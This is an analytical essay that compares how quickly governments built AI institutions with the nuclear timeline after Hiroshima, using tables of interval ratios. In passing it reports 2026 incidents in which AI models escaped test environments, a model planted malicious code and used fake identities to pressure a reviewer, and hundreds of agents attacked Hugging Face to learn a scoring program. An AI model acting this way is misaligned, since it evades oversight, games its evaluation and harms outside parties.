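Two experts writing after the break-in still thought that AI had not had its decisive moment. Their September essay for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, which appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, argues that politicians need public support for strict controls, and that the public will not give it while the danger seems abstract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. These reports alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale harm. The experts therefore doubt that such incidents alone could sustain the pressure that lasting oversight needs. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea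 IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, adds that nothing comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki has yet turned AI's risks from theory into undeniable fact.

The claim about harm is hard to dispute, but the claim about pressure is a prediction that the two experts made within weeks of the events.

Chesterman (2021), Bodini (2024) and Wasil (2024), all reviewed by Hatz, contrast the lack of international consensus on AI's risks with what Hatz calls "the unified response" to Hiroshima. That response was unified only about the danger, since Washington and Moscow soon disagreed about how to control it. Chesterman wrote before ChatGPT was released, and all three wrote before the incidents of 2026.

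Those incidents did not produce agreement on the danger either, whereas in 1946 no serious person doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, published the same month, called the argument for such an outcome vague and instead predicted "crisis risks", events that might cause panic and some deaths but would not end civilisation.

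Several people expect governments to act only after a disaster. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* quotes the view that history suggests nobody will do anything "until the AI starts killing people". In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) cites a Chatham House paper that says countries will need a major crisis before they coordinate on AI, and he finds even that too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster at over 90 per cent and fears that an AI Hiroshima would not unite people enough to deal with the danger, because companies are competing for profit and the United States and China for power. The nuclear record gives this fear some support, since Hiroshima made Stalin hurry to build his own bomb.

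### A count with no beginning

If the AI disaster is still to come, governments have founded their AI institutions before the start event. If an AI disaster had struck on 7 October 2026, the interval from the disaster to the founding of Britain's AI safety institute would have been −1,070 days. The public institutions for nuclear weapons all came after Hiroshima.

On this view, AI governance looks early, and it deserves some credit for that. Governments have debated AI in public for years, whereas wartime secrecy prevented such debate about nuclear weapons. But nobody can say how early AI governance is, because measuring an interval requires two dates and one is missing. Using a provisional figure does not help, because dividing −1,070 days by the 360 days from Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act gives about −3, and a negative ratio cannot describe how fast a government responded to an event.

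Another problem with the provisional figure is that it grows even if the institute's staff do nothing, because each day without a disaster adds a day to the institute's lead. By contrast, each day without an AI counterpart to the IAEA makes AI governance look slower. A writer could therefore use the lack of a disaster to praise governments and, at the same time, the lack of such a body to criticise them.

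Counting from disasters also penalises prevention. The testing institutes would get credit for arriving early only if they failed to prevent a catastrophe, because otherwise the count would never start. Other industries offer a way to avoid this. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reports that one of the field's pioneers wants governments to treat AI like medicine or aviation. Regulators in those industries check a drug or an aircraft before the public uses it, so their speed can be measured from the product's arrival. This is a reason to count from a release such as ChatGPT or GPT-4.

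An AI disaster might not have a date. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford University, compares the danger to nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. It objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of the weapons themselves. War on the Rocks similarly notes that a bomb does harm directly, while a released AI model does harm later, when people misuse it on a large scale. Such harm could build up over years in many countries. Historians might then have to choose a start date by convention, as economists do when they date a recession.

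Harm from AI can also be hard to separate from harm by other means. According to GZERO Media, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships. This was physical harm, but few people would call it the first AI disaster, because Iran could have attacked without AI and people blame the government that gave the order. At Hiroshima the cause was clear, since one new weapon did all the damage in a single morning.

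### Which nuclear year AI has reached

People who think AI has not had its Hiroshima often liken AI today to nuclear technology a few years before the bombing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared himself with Szilárd, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, and tells his staff to read a history of the making of the atomic bomb. The comparison suggests that AI is now where nuclear technology was in 1939, though Szilárd was still campaigning in 1945. Unlike Szilárd, Amodei runs a company that builds the technology he warns about.

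Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for controls on AI, chose 1942, the year Fermi's reactor first ran. He told the *Guardian* in May 2024 that the reactor had alarmed physicists because it removed the biggest obstacle to a bomb, and that AI models able to pass for human in conversation were a similar warning. The bomb fell on Hiroshima 978 days after the reactor started. If GPT-4's release is treated as the equivalent event, the same interval ended on 16 November 2025, and no comparable disaster had happened by then. This does not refute Tegmark, because he was not giving a timetable, but it shows that the comparison is little help in predicting when a disaster might happen.

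Tegmark compared AI with the 1942 reactor to argue for control, but American officials have used the same period to argue for moving faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, would be the counterpart to the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. If so, AI has not yet had its equivalent of that test, and governments today are acting before the technology comparable to the bomb exists.

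Other writers choose a later year. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, starts from Oppenheimer's 1953 remark that America and the Soviet Union were like two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He links it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has reason to betray the other. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and he thinks something like this kept the Cold War stable. He doubts that this applies to AI, which changes too much from month to month. He prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and both crash unless one swerves.

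Someone can propose an AI version of the IAEA, which was founded in 1957, without believing that AI has reached the equivalent of that year. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI often cites the agency and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held it up as a guide. Cooper wants international rules before any AI Hiroshima, which in nuclear terms means setting up the agency before the bombing of Hiroshima.

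Comparisons with Oppenheimer are even vaguer. War on the Rocks says many people liken AI's developers to him. An "Oppenheimer moment" could refer to the first bomb test in 1945, the plan for international ownership that he helped write in 1946, or his 1953 comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came after the first two and before the third.

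Hatz finds that early academic studies tended to look at the 1940s. Those that examined 1938 to 1945 implicitly compared that period with the present, when researchers expect much more powerful AI soon. More recent studies more often compare AI with the period of the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. Hatz thinks this apparent shift reflects AI's rapid development, and warns that the best comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

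The shift is less clear-cut than that summary suggests. Nindler discussed the IAEA as a model in 2019 and Chesterman in 2021, before Ord published his study of the bomb's development in 2022. Hatz included only works that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear case, so the review cannot show which point in nuclear history scholars in general would compare to the present. The change of subject may also reflect what funders and governments were asking for. After several countries had set up testing institutes, more people wanted to know how inspectors work.

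Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) offer a test that does not depend on the mood of the time. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of the bomb. They think the United States and China will not reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what would count as stability. By that test, AI has not reached the equivalent of the late 1960s, however advanced the technology is.

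These comparisons affect the count by changing what AI governance should be measured against. Governments are well ahead if AI today is comparable to nuclear technology in 1942, when no public nuclear institution existed, but behind if the comparable year is 1957, because no international body inspects AI laboratories. People usually choose the year based on which feature of AI they already consider most important.

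### Candidates from 2026

The events of 2026 gave people new reasons to say that AI's decisive moment had arrived. One candidate is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated the model in March and estimated that it could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Garton Ash describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Mythos model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure the human reviewer. This is evidence of a dangerous ability, but nobody outside the test suffered a disaster, so the model is a closer parallel to the Chicago reactor than to Hiroshima.

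The intrusion into Hugging Face comes closer, because the victim was a real company. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

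Political scientists define a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes or could cause harm and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The intrusion partly fits this definition. It was sudden and could have done much more harm than it did, but it is doubtful that it was rare, since other companies soon reported incidents of the same kind.

Public alarm peaked two months later, in response to a warning. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that his post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower AI development. Coxon's resignation could serve as an AI counterpart to 1939, when Szilárd and Einstein gave their warning, although theirs was in a private letter and his was public.

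Two government responses came at the end of the month. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The table gives the number of days to each response.

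| Start event in 2026 | US–China dialogue announced, 25 September | White House accord signed, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins, 11 July | 76 | 80 |
| Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 71 | 75 |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | 13 | 17 |

By these figures, governments reacted within weeks or months. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a UN atomic energy commission 143 days after Hiroshima, about twice the 71 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the dialogue with China. This comparison is fairer than most because each agreement only committed two rivals to talk.

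The response times in the table are short partly because little time has passed. Hugging Face's disclosure was 83 days old on 7 October, so the table cannot include any response that took longer than that. Comparing both cases at the same age would be fairer. The first joint declaration on atomic energy came 101 days after Hiroshima, so AI was slightly ahead at 83 days.

But a count from July 2026 leaves out earlier government action, including the Bletchley declaration and the testing institutes. It also puts the EU AI Act 714 days before the start event, so the Act can't have been a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It is also unclear whether the intrusion caused the two September responses. Trump announced the dialogue with China after a summit that also dealt with tariffs. Earlier that month he had rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the accord fits the preference for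 letting companies regulate themselves that TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* attributes to him.

The more basic objection is that the events of 2026 caused limited harm. An event that most people barely noticed cannot serve as a start event the way Hiroshima did, and the responses to it may fade as quickly as the news coverage. Financial interest is another reason for doubt, as GZERO Media points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and that such companies gain when people believe their models are immensely powerful.

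Yet a disaster far less deadly than Hiroshima can also change the rules. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the AlexNet team, told the *Guardian* that a serious AI incident, such as an attack on banks or power stations, might resemble the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The meltdown killed nobody directly, but American regulators tightened their rules for reactors afterwards. TechRadar reports that Hinton thinks AI regulation may need a crisis of this kind. If his comparison is right, the event that sets AI's start date could be much smaller than Hiroshima, though still larger than anything that happened in the summer of 2026.

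What counts as a sufficient response is also disputable. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A voluntary accord and a diplomatic channel do little to help with domestic governance. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but bills have no legal force until they pass. The Atomic Energy Act became law 360 days after Hiroshima. To match that, counting from Hugging Face's disclosure, a binding AI law would have to be enacted by 11 July 2027.

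## The result for every pair of start dates

Counting from the summer of 2026 leaves out almost everything governments had already done about AI, much more than counting from any of the four earlier AI start events, from AlexNet to GPT-4. Pairing each of these four with the letter, the reactor and Hiroshima gives the twelve pairings.

Three pairs of finish events are similar enough to compare: the first broad law on each technology, the first national body and the first United Nations body. Each cell in the tables gives the AI interval divided by the nuclear interval, so a ratio below 1 means AI governance was faster. The brackets show the two intervals in days.

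### The first law

The nuclear count ends when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act and runs from 1.0 to 7.0 years, depending on which of the three nuclear start events is used. The AI count ends when the EU AI Act came into force and runs from 1.4 to 11.8 years, depending on which of the four AI start events is used.

| AI start event | Letter (2,556) | Reactor (1,338) | Hiroshima (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
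| AlexNet (4,310) | 1.69 | 3.22 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3 (1,526) | 0.60 | 1.14 | 4.24 |
| ChatGPT (610) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4 (506) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.41 |

AI governance was faster in five of the twelve pairings. For the same two laws, AI legislation took a fifth as long as nuclear legislation when measured from GPT-4 and the letter, but twelve times as long when measured from AlexNet and Hiroshima.

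The two laws are comparable in that each was a major power's first broad, binding statute on its technology, and legislators passed both without knowing how the technology would develop. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the US Congress conceded that nobody could yet determine what civilian atomic energy would do to society. But the American law was far more drastic, moving every part of the atomic programme from the Army to a five-member civilian commission and keeping the wartime controls on information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the only other US statute to set up a programme of this kind is the 1954 Act that replaced it. The EU left AI in private hands and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), put no duties on most AI systems. One would expect a milder law to pass sooner but 27 countries to take longer than one, so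 it is hard to say which side the comparison favours.

Both laws also have more than one possible finish date. The nuclear count ends when Truman signed the law, whereas the AI count ends when the EU AI Act came into force. European Sources Online dates the Act's signing to 13 June 2024, 49 days earlier. AI is still faster in five pairings if both counts end at signing. The same is true if the AI count ends a year after the Act came into force, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

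The result is different if the end date for AI is when the strict duties for high-risk systems take effect, which the EU has postponed until at least December 2027. A fair nuclear counterpart is 1 January 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission took over, according to the US Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*. With those two end dates, AI would be faster only when ChatGPT or GPT-4 is paired with the letter.

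Choosing another country's law has a larger effect. China's generative-AI measures came into force on 15 August 2023, almost a year before the EU AI Act. With them as the finish event, AI is faster in eight pairings instead of five. The ratio of AI's time to nuclear's falls below 1 for GPT-3 with the reactor (from 1.14 to 0.88), ChatGPT with Hiroshima (from 1.69 to 0.72) and GPT-4 with Hiroshima (from 1.41 to 0.43).

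Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* calls these measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI, though the deep-synthesis rules already covered some of the same software. Seven agencies issued the measures jointly, without a legislative vote, and they apply only to generative AI. They are therefore a weaker match for the 1946 Act than the EU's law is, and they came faster partly because they were a smaller undertaking.

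A stricter comparison would use the same country on both sides. The United States built the bomb and passed the Atomic Energy Act, and many of the leading AI companies are American, but Congress has passed no comparable AI law. The AI interval is therefore still running, but it is already long enough to settle most of the pairings. On 7 October 2026, 1,407 days had passed since ChatGPT's release, more than the 1,338 days from the reactor to the Act. AI is certain to be slower in eight of the twelve pairings. It will also be slower in a ninth, GPT-4 with the reactor, if Congress passes no such law by 11 November 2026. The other three pairings all measure the nuclear interval from the letter, and without an AI law the last of them stays undecided until March 2030.

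AI is therefore faster in five pairings when the EU's law is used, eight with China's and at most four with an American one. The start dates are the same in all three cases.

### The first national body

When the finish event is the first national body, the nuclear intervals stay the same, because the Atomic Energy Commission is dated by the Act that created it. For AI, that body is Britain's AI safety institute, which the government launched 11.1 years after AlexNet, 3.4 after GPT-3, 0.9 after ChatGPT and 0.6 after GPT-4.

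| AI start event | Letter (2,556) | Reactor (1,338) | Hiroshima (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (4,037) | 1.58 | 3.02 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3 (1,253) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 3.48 |
| ChatGPT (337) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 (233) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

AI was faster in eight pairings, but two of those were close to ties. Counting from ChatGPT and Hiroshima, AI took 337 days and nuclear took 360, a ratio of 0.94. Counting from GPT-3 and the reactor gives the same ratio, but the intervals are much longer.

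The commission and the institute were each the first permanent national body devoted to its technology, but their powers were very different. The commission ran the American atomic programme, including bomb production. The institute, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), "is not a regulator", is not responsible for decisions to release a model and does not certify any system as safe.

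The near-tie with Hiroshima also depends on which day counts as the founding. The commission took over from the Army 153 days after Truman signed the Act, while the institute had staff at its launch. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as a permanent form of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce and says researchers were already in place. If the founding is the day each body started work, the ratio for ChatGPT and Hiroshima falls from 0.94 to 0.66.

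Other dates for the institute make less difference. Donelan (2023) wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the launch. Using that date shortens the interval since ChatGPT's release to 330 days and lowers the ratio to 0.92.

One could also end the AI interval at the taskforce itself, which the department calls the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The ratio for ChatGPT and Hiroshima would then be between 0.34 and 0.42. But someone who accepts a temporary body for AI has to consider temporary nuclear ones too, such as Roosevelt's uranium committee of 1939. That committee is left out because it existed to fund experiments, whereas the taskforce was meant to assess risks. With any of these dates for the British body and the 1946 Act as the nuclear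 endpoint, AI governance remains faster in eight pairings.

### The first United Nations body

The General Assembly created the UNAEC 6.5 years after the letter, 3.1 years after the reactor and half a year after Hiroshima. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 12.9 years after AlexNet, 5.2 years after GPT-3, 2.7 years after ChatGPT and 2.5 years after GPT-4. The United Nations calls the panel the first global scientific body on AI.

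| AI start event | Letter (2,367) | Reactor (1,149) | Hiroshima (171) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (4,700) | 1.99 | 4.09 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3 (1,916) | 0.81 | 1.67 | 11.2 |
| ChatGPT (1,000) | 0.42 | 0.87 | 5.85 |
| GPT-4 (896) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 5.24 |

AI governance was faster in five pairings, none of which starts the nuclear count at Hiroshima. In the pairings that do, the nuclear body came at least five times as fast as the AI one.

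The two bodies are a better match than the commission and the institute because neither had power over governments or companies, but the Assembly asked them to do different things. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* gave seats to Canada and each government on the Security Council, and told the members to "proceed with the utmost despatch" on the proposals for control that the Washington declaration had called for.

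The AI panel's members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), their annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they must leave out military uses of AI.

The UNAEC's task was much harder and governments still agreed to it sooner, so on this point the Hiroshima column, if anything, favors AI. The other two columns, which start in 1939 and 1942, are unfair to the nuclear side because they count years when a UN body was impossible. Of the 2,367 days between the 1939 letter and the vote that created the UNAEC, 2,353 passed before there was a General Assembly to hold a vote. All five pairings in which AI was faster start from 1939 or 1942.

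AI is still faster in five pairings under two other choices of finish dates. The first ends the AI count on 22 September 2024, 662 days after ChatGPT's release, when the Assembly decided in principle to create the AI panel. The second ends the nuclear count at the UNAEC's opening session in June 1946 and the AI count at the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

Nine of the twelve pairs of start dates give the same answer whether the finish event is the EU law, the Chinese measures, the national bodies or the UN bodies. AI governance is always slower when counted from AlexNet, and also when GPT-3 is paired with Hiroshima. It is always faster when GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4 is paired with the letter, and when ChatGPT or GPT-4 is paired with the reactor. The answer depends on the finish event for only three pairs: GPT-3 with the reactor, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 with Hiroshima. Like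 the last two pairs, many popular comparisons start from the bombing and a famous AI release, so their writers can reach either conclusion by choosing which institution to compare.

### The IAEA against a testing institute

One comparison, between the IAEA (founded in July 1957) and Britain's AI safety institute, gives the same answer for every pair of start dates.

| AI start event | Letter (6,571) | Reactor (5,353) | Hiroshima (4,375) |
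|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (4,037) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3 (1,253) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (337) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 (233) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

AI governance is faster for all twelve pairs of start dates. Even AlexNet and Hiroshima, the pair least favourable to AI, give a ratio below 1. But the comparison is between two different kinds of institution, so the result is less secure than it looks.

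The IAEA needed the consent of many governments twice, because states had to ratify its statute after a conference had approved it. By the dates in the IAEA's *Statute*, ratification alone took 279 days, longer than the time from GPT-4's release to the launch of the British institute. Britain launched its institute seven days after the prime minister announced it.

The IAEA and the British institute differ as much in their powers as in their procedure. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA can inspect a country's facilities and report what it finds to its 35-country board. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but the board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The British institute has no comparable right to enter a laboratory, at home or abroad, and no council to report to.

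Belfield divides the path from such institutes to an AI counterpart of the IAEA into five phases. The national institutes first test new models, then share their methods through a network. Governments then agree on common safeguards at summits, begin checking that companies comply, and finally try out inspections of data centres. On this view, the British institute belongs to the first phase and an inspectorate like the IAEA to the fifth, so comparing the two means comparing the start of one process with a late stage of another.

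Requiring both bodies to be international does not solve the problem. If the UN's AI panel replaces the British institute, AI governance is faster in eleven pairings and slower only when AlexNet is paired with Hiroshima (1.07). The General Assembly created the panel by a vote, and the panel has nothing to inspect.

A writer who wanted AI governance to look slow could make the opposite mistake and compare the UNAEC, which could only study and recommend, with an AI inspectorate that does not exist. By 7 October 2026, AI governance had already taken longer than nuclear governance in nine of those twelve pairings.

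### Why short intervals change more

A short formula explains why the start date matters most for early institutions. If an interval lasts T days and the start moves back by d days, the new interval is

T + d = T × (1 + d ÷ T)

so the interval grows by a factor of 1 + d ÷ T. The smaller T is, the larger the factor. Moving from Hiroshima to the letter adds 2,196 days, and moving from GPT-4 to AlexNet adds 3,804.

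| Finish event | Days from the latest start event | Days from the earliest | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNAEC, 1946 | 171 | 2,367 | 13.8 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 360 | 2,556 | 7.1 |
| IAEA, 1957 | 4,375 | 6,571 | 1.5 |
| China's generative-AI measures, 2023 | 154 | 3,958 | 25.7 |
| UK AI safety institute, 2023 | 233 | 4,037 | 17.3 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 506 | 4,310 | 8.5 |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 | 896 | 4,700 | 5.2 |

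For any pair of finish events, the lowest ratio combines the letter with GPT-4, and the highest combines Hiroshima with AlexNet. Going from the lowest to the highest changes both start dates, so their factors multiply. For the first law, the factors are 7.1 and 8.5, so the highest ratio (12.0) is about 60 times the lowest (0.20). The highest ratio is about 73 times the lowest for the UN bodies and about 123 times for the national bodies.

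For the IAEA and the British institute the figure is only 26, because the IAEA's intervals are long and change relatively little whether they start in 1939 or 1945. The start date therefore matters much less when the nuclear count ends in 1957 than when it ends in 1946.

The same arithmetic shows that disputes over exact start dates matter more when the interval is short. Starting the nuclear count when Sachs delivered Einstein's letter, 70 days after the date on it, shortens the interval to the Atomic Energy Act by less than 3 per cent. Starting 70 days after Hiroshima, rather than on the day of the bombing, would shorten the interval from Hiroshima to the Act by 19 per cent.

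The choice of AI start date matters so much at present partly because AI institutions are young. If governments adopted a new AI treaty on 1 January 2050, it would come 37.2 years after AlexNet and 26.8 years after GPT-4, so the first interval would be only 1.4 times as long as the second. The disagreement about the start date would remain, but the choice would affect the result much less.

### An AI inspectorate as an open interval

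Governments have not yet founded an AI counterpart of the IAEA, which would be an international inspectorate for AI laboratories or data centres. To match the IAEA's speed, they would have to found one within the time the IAEA took, counted from whichever AI start event is chosen.

| AI start event | Matching the letter | Matching the reactor | Matching Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | October 2030 | June 2027 | October 2024 |
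| GPT-3 | May 2038 | January 2035 | May 2032 |
| ChatGPT | November 2040 | July 2037 | November 2034 |
| GPT-4 | March 2041 | November 2037 | March 2035 |

The date for the pairing of AlexNet and Hiroshima, 5 October 2024, has already passed without an AI inspectorate, so AI governance is slower in that pairing whatever happens next. AI governance would be faster in the other eleven pairings if governments founded an inspectorate tomorrow, but that number falls by one each time another date passes without an inspectorate. The next date is 10 June 2027. Half of the twelve will have passed by late January 2035, and the last is 10 March 2041.

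The first and last dates are 6,000 days apart, or more than sixteen years. This is the sum of the 2,196 days between the letter and Hiroshima and the 3,804 days between AlexNet and GPT-4. So two people may agree about every fact of nuclear and AI history even if one says the world is late in creating an "IAEA for AI" and the other says it has until the 2040s.

The dates also depend on what an inspectorate must be able to do. The IAEA had no inspectors in July 1957, and Belfield notes that its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency with a statute and an office but no access to any data centre would therefore match the IAEA at its founding. If the standard is instead the IAEA's first inspection, in 1962, every date in the table becomes about five years later, and even the pairing of AlexNet with Hiroshima becomes undecided.

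Counting from the proposal for an agency leaves less time. Eisenhower's speech proposing the IAEA came 1,329 days before the agency's statute took effect. Belfield dates the first proposals for an AI counterpart to the middle of 2023, and the same interval from then ends in early 2027.

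## Rules for choosing which dates to pair

Some of the twelve pairings are hard to defend. Einstein's letter was a private warning to one man and GPT-4 was a commercial product, yet pairing them gives the lowest ratio for a first law (0.20). A writer who prefers one pairing to another needs a reason that does not depend on the result. Four tests can supply one:

- **Role:** the start event did the same job in both histories, such as warning a government, proving feasibility or alerting the public.
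- **Recognition:** informed people could tell at the time that the event was important.
- **Knowledge:** people with the power to act knew about it.
- **Order:** it came before the response it is meant to explain.

A pairing is role-matched if it passes the role test. The tests are adapted from rules in political science, medical research and statistics, where people have long had to decide when to start counting and which results to report.

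### Focusing events and policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why officials take up some problems and ignore others. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his three streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that someone has ready as solutions, and politics, which includes the party in power and the national mood. A policy window opens when advocates can join all three, and it soon closes. No window for controlling the bomb could open in 1939, because Einstein's letter gave Roosevelt a problem but no proposal for control, and secrecy then kept the subject out of politics.

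Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for anything that brings a problem to officials' attention, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's definition is stricter and also requires the harm to be concentrated in one place or community. The Hugging Face intrusion only partly met his definition. Hiroshima fits it closely, although Truman and his advisers knew beforehand, while nearly all of Congress found out with everyone else.

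ChatGPT fits the definition of a focusing event less well, because its release caused no concentrated harm. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, also separates focusing events from technological changes, which can look sudden but tend to build up over time. ChatGPT is closer to what Kingdon calls a symbol, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Such symbols catch on because they express something people already vaguely sense, and legislators were talking more about AI every year before ChatGPT.

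An event can alert the public without meeting Birkland's definition. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of several diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. They concluded that Covid-19 had a profound effect on both the news and congressional agendas, although it was not a classic focusing event because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. ChatGPT can therefore pass the role test for public awareness even though its release was not a disaster.

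Birkland calls his theory "retrodictive" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get. The recognition test can therefore require only that people saw the event was important, not that they predicted which laws would follow.

He looks for an event's effects in the two years after it, though he accepts that some take much longer. The Atomic Energy Act came within two years of Hiroshima, and Britain's AI safety institute and the EU AI Act came within two years of ChatGPT. The UN's AI panel came nine months after the two-year limit, and the IAEA came ten years after it. We can still measure the time between the start event and the creation of each body, but it is harder to argue that the event led to either one.

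### Time zero

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use patients' records to find out whether a treatment works. In a randomised trial, doctors check that a patient is eligible, assign the treatment and start following the patient at about the same moment, called time zero. Researchers using existing records have to choose time zero afterwards. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 such drug studies. More than 75 per cent of them had at least one avoidable bias from a badly aligned time zero.

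One such bias comes from immortal time, a period when the outcome cannot happen because of how the researcher set up the study. Suppose doctors diagnose ten patients on the same day and put five of them on a waiting list for an operation six months later. The operation does not affect survival, and in each group of five, the patients live for 2, 4, 12, 18 and 24 months, an average of 12.

Suppose a researcher later sorts the ten patients by whether they had the operation. The three who had it survived an average of 18 months, and the seven who did not survived an average of 9.4. The useless operation seems to have almost doubled survival because the two patients who died while waiting now count as untreated, and everyone in the treated group had to live at least six months to be in it. If the researcher instead sorts the patients by whether they were on the waiting list at diagnosis, both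 groups average 12 months.

*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes a study with this error, which found that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. The winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis found no significant difference. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that tried several designs on the same question. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly bad outcomes occur with and without the treatment, was 0.56 with immortal time in the design, which suggests a large benefit, and 1.12 without it, which suggests none.

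In the nuclear comparison the outcome is the founding of an institution, so immortal time makes governments look slow. Congress could not pass a law about a secret bomb project, so it could not have passed the Atomic Energy Act in the 2,196 days between the letter and Hiroshima. The AI intervals have no such period, because every AI start event was public. The knowledge test guards against pairing the letter with GPT-4, which would compare an interval that is 86 per cent immortal time with one that has none.

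The role test also has a medical counterpart. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, ask whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. A researcher might measure survival from the award for winners and from the publication of a similar discovery for other scientists. Each date sounds reasonable, but the comparison favours the winners because they had to survive from publication to award. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* gives the general rule that time zero must be aligned across everyone in a study as well as within each group. By the same reasoning, a nuclear start date and an AI start date can each be sensible but make a bad pair.

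Hansford and colleagues also warn against sorting patients by information that emerged after follow-up began. Picking AlexNet as the start date for AI because deep learning later succeeded is a similar error, which the recognition test is meant to prevent.

AI has had no disaster to count from, and medicine's way of handling missing start dates doesn't solve this problem. Patients who never take a drug have no first prescription to count from, as *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* explains, so researchers can match each of them to a patient who starts the drug and use the same start date for both. This method doesn't work for AI because it requires many cases to match, and there is only one history of AI.

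### Reporting every defensible choice

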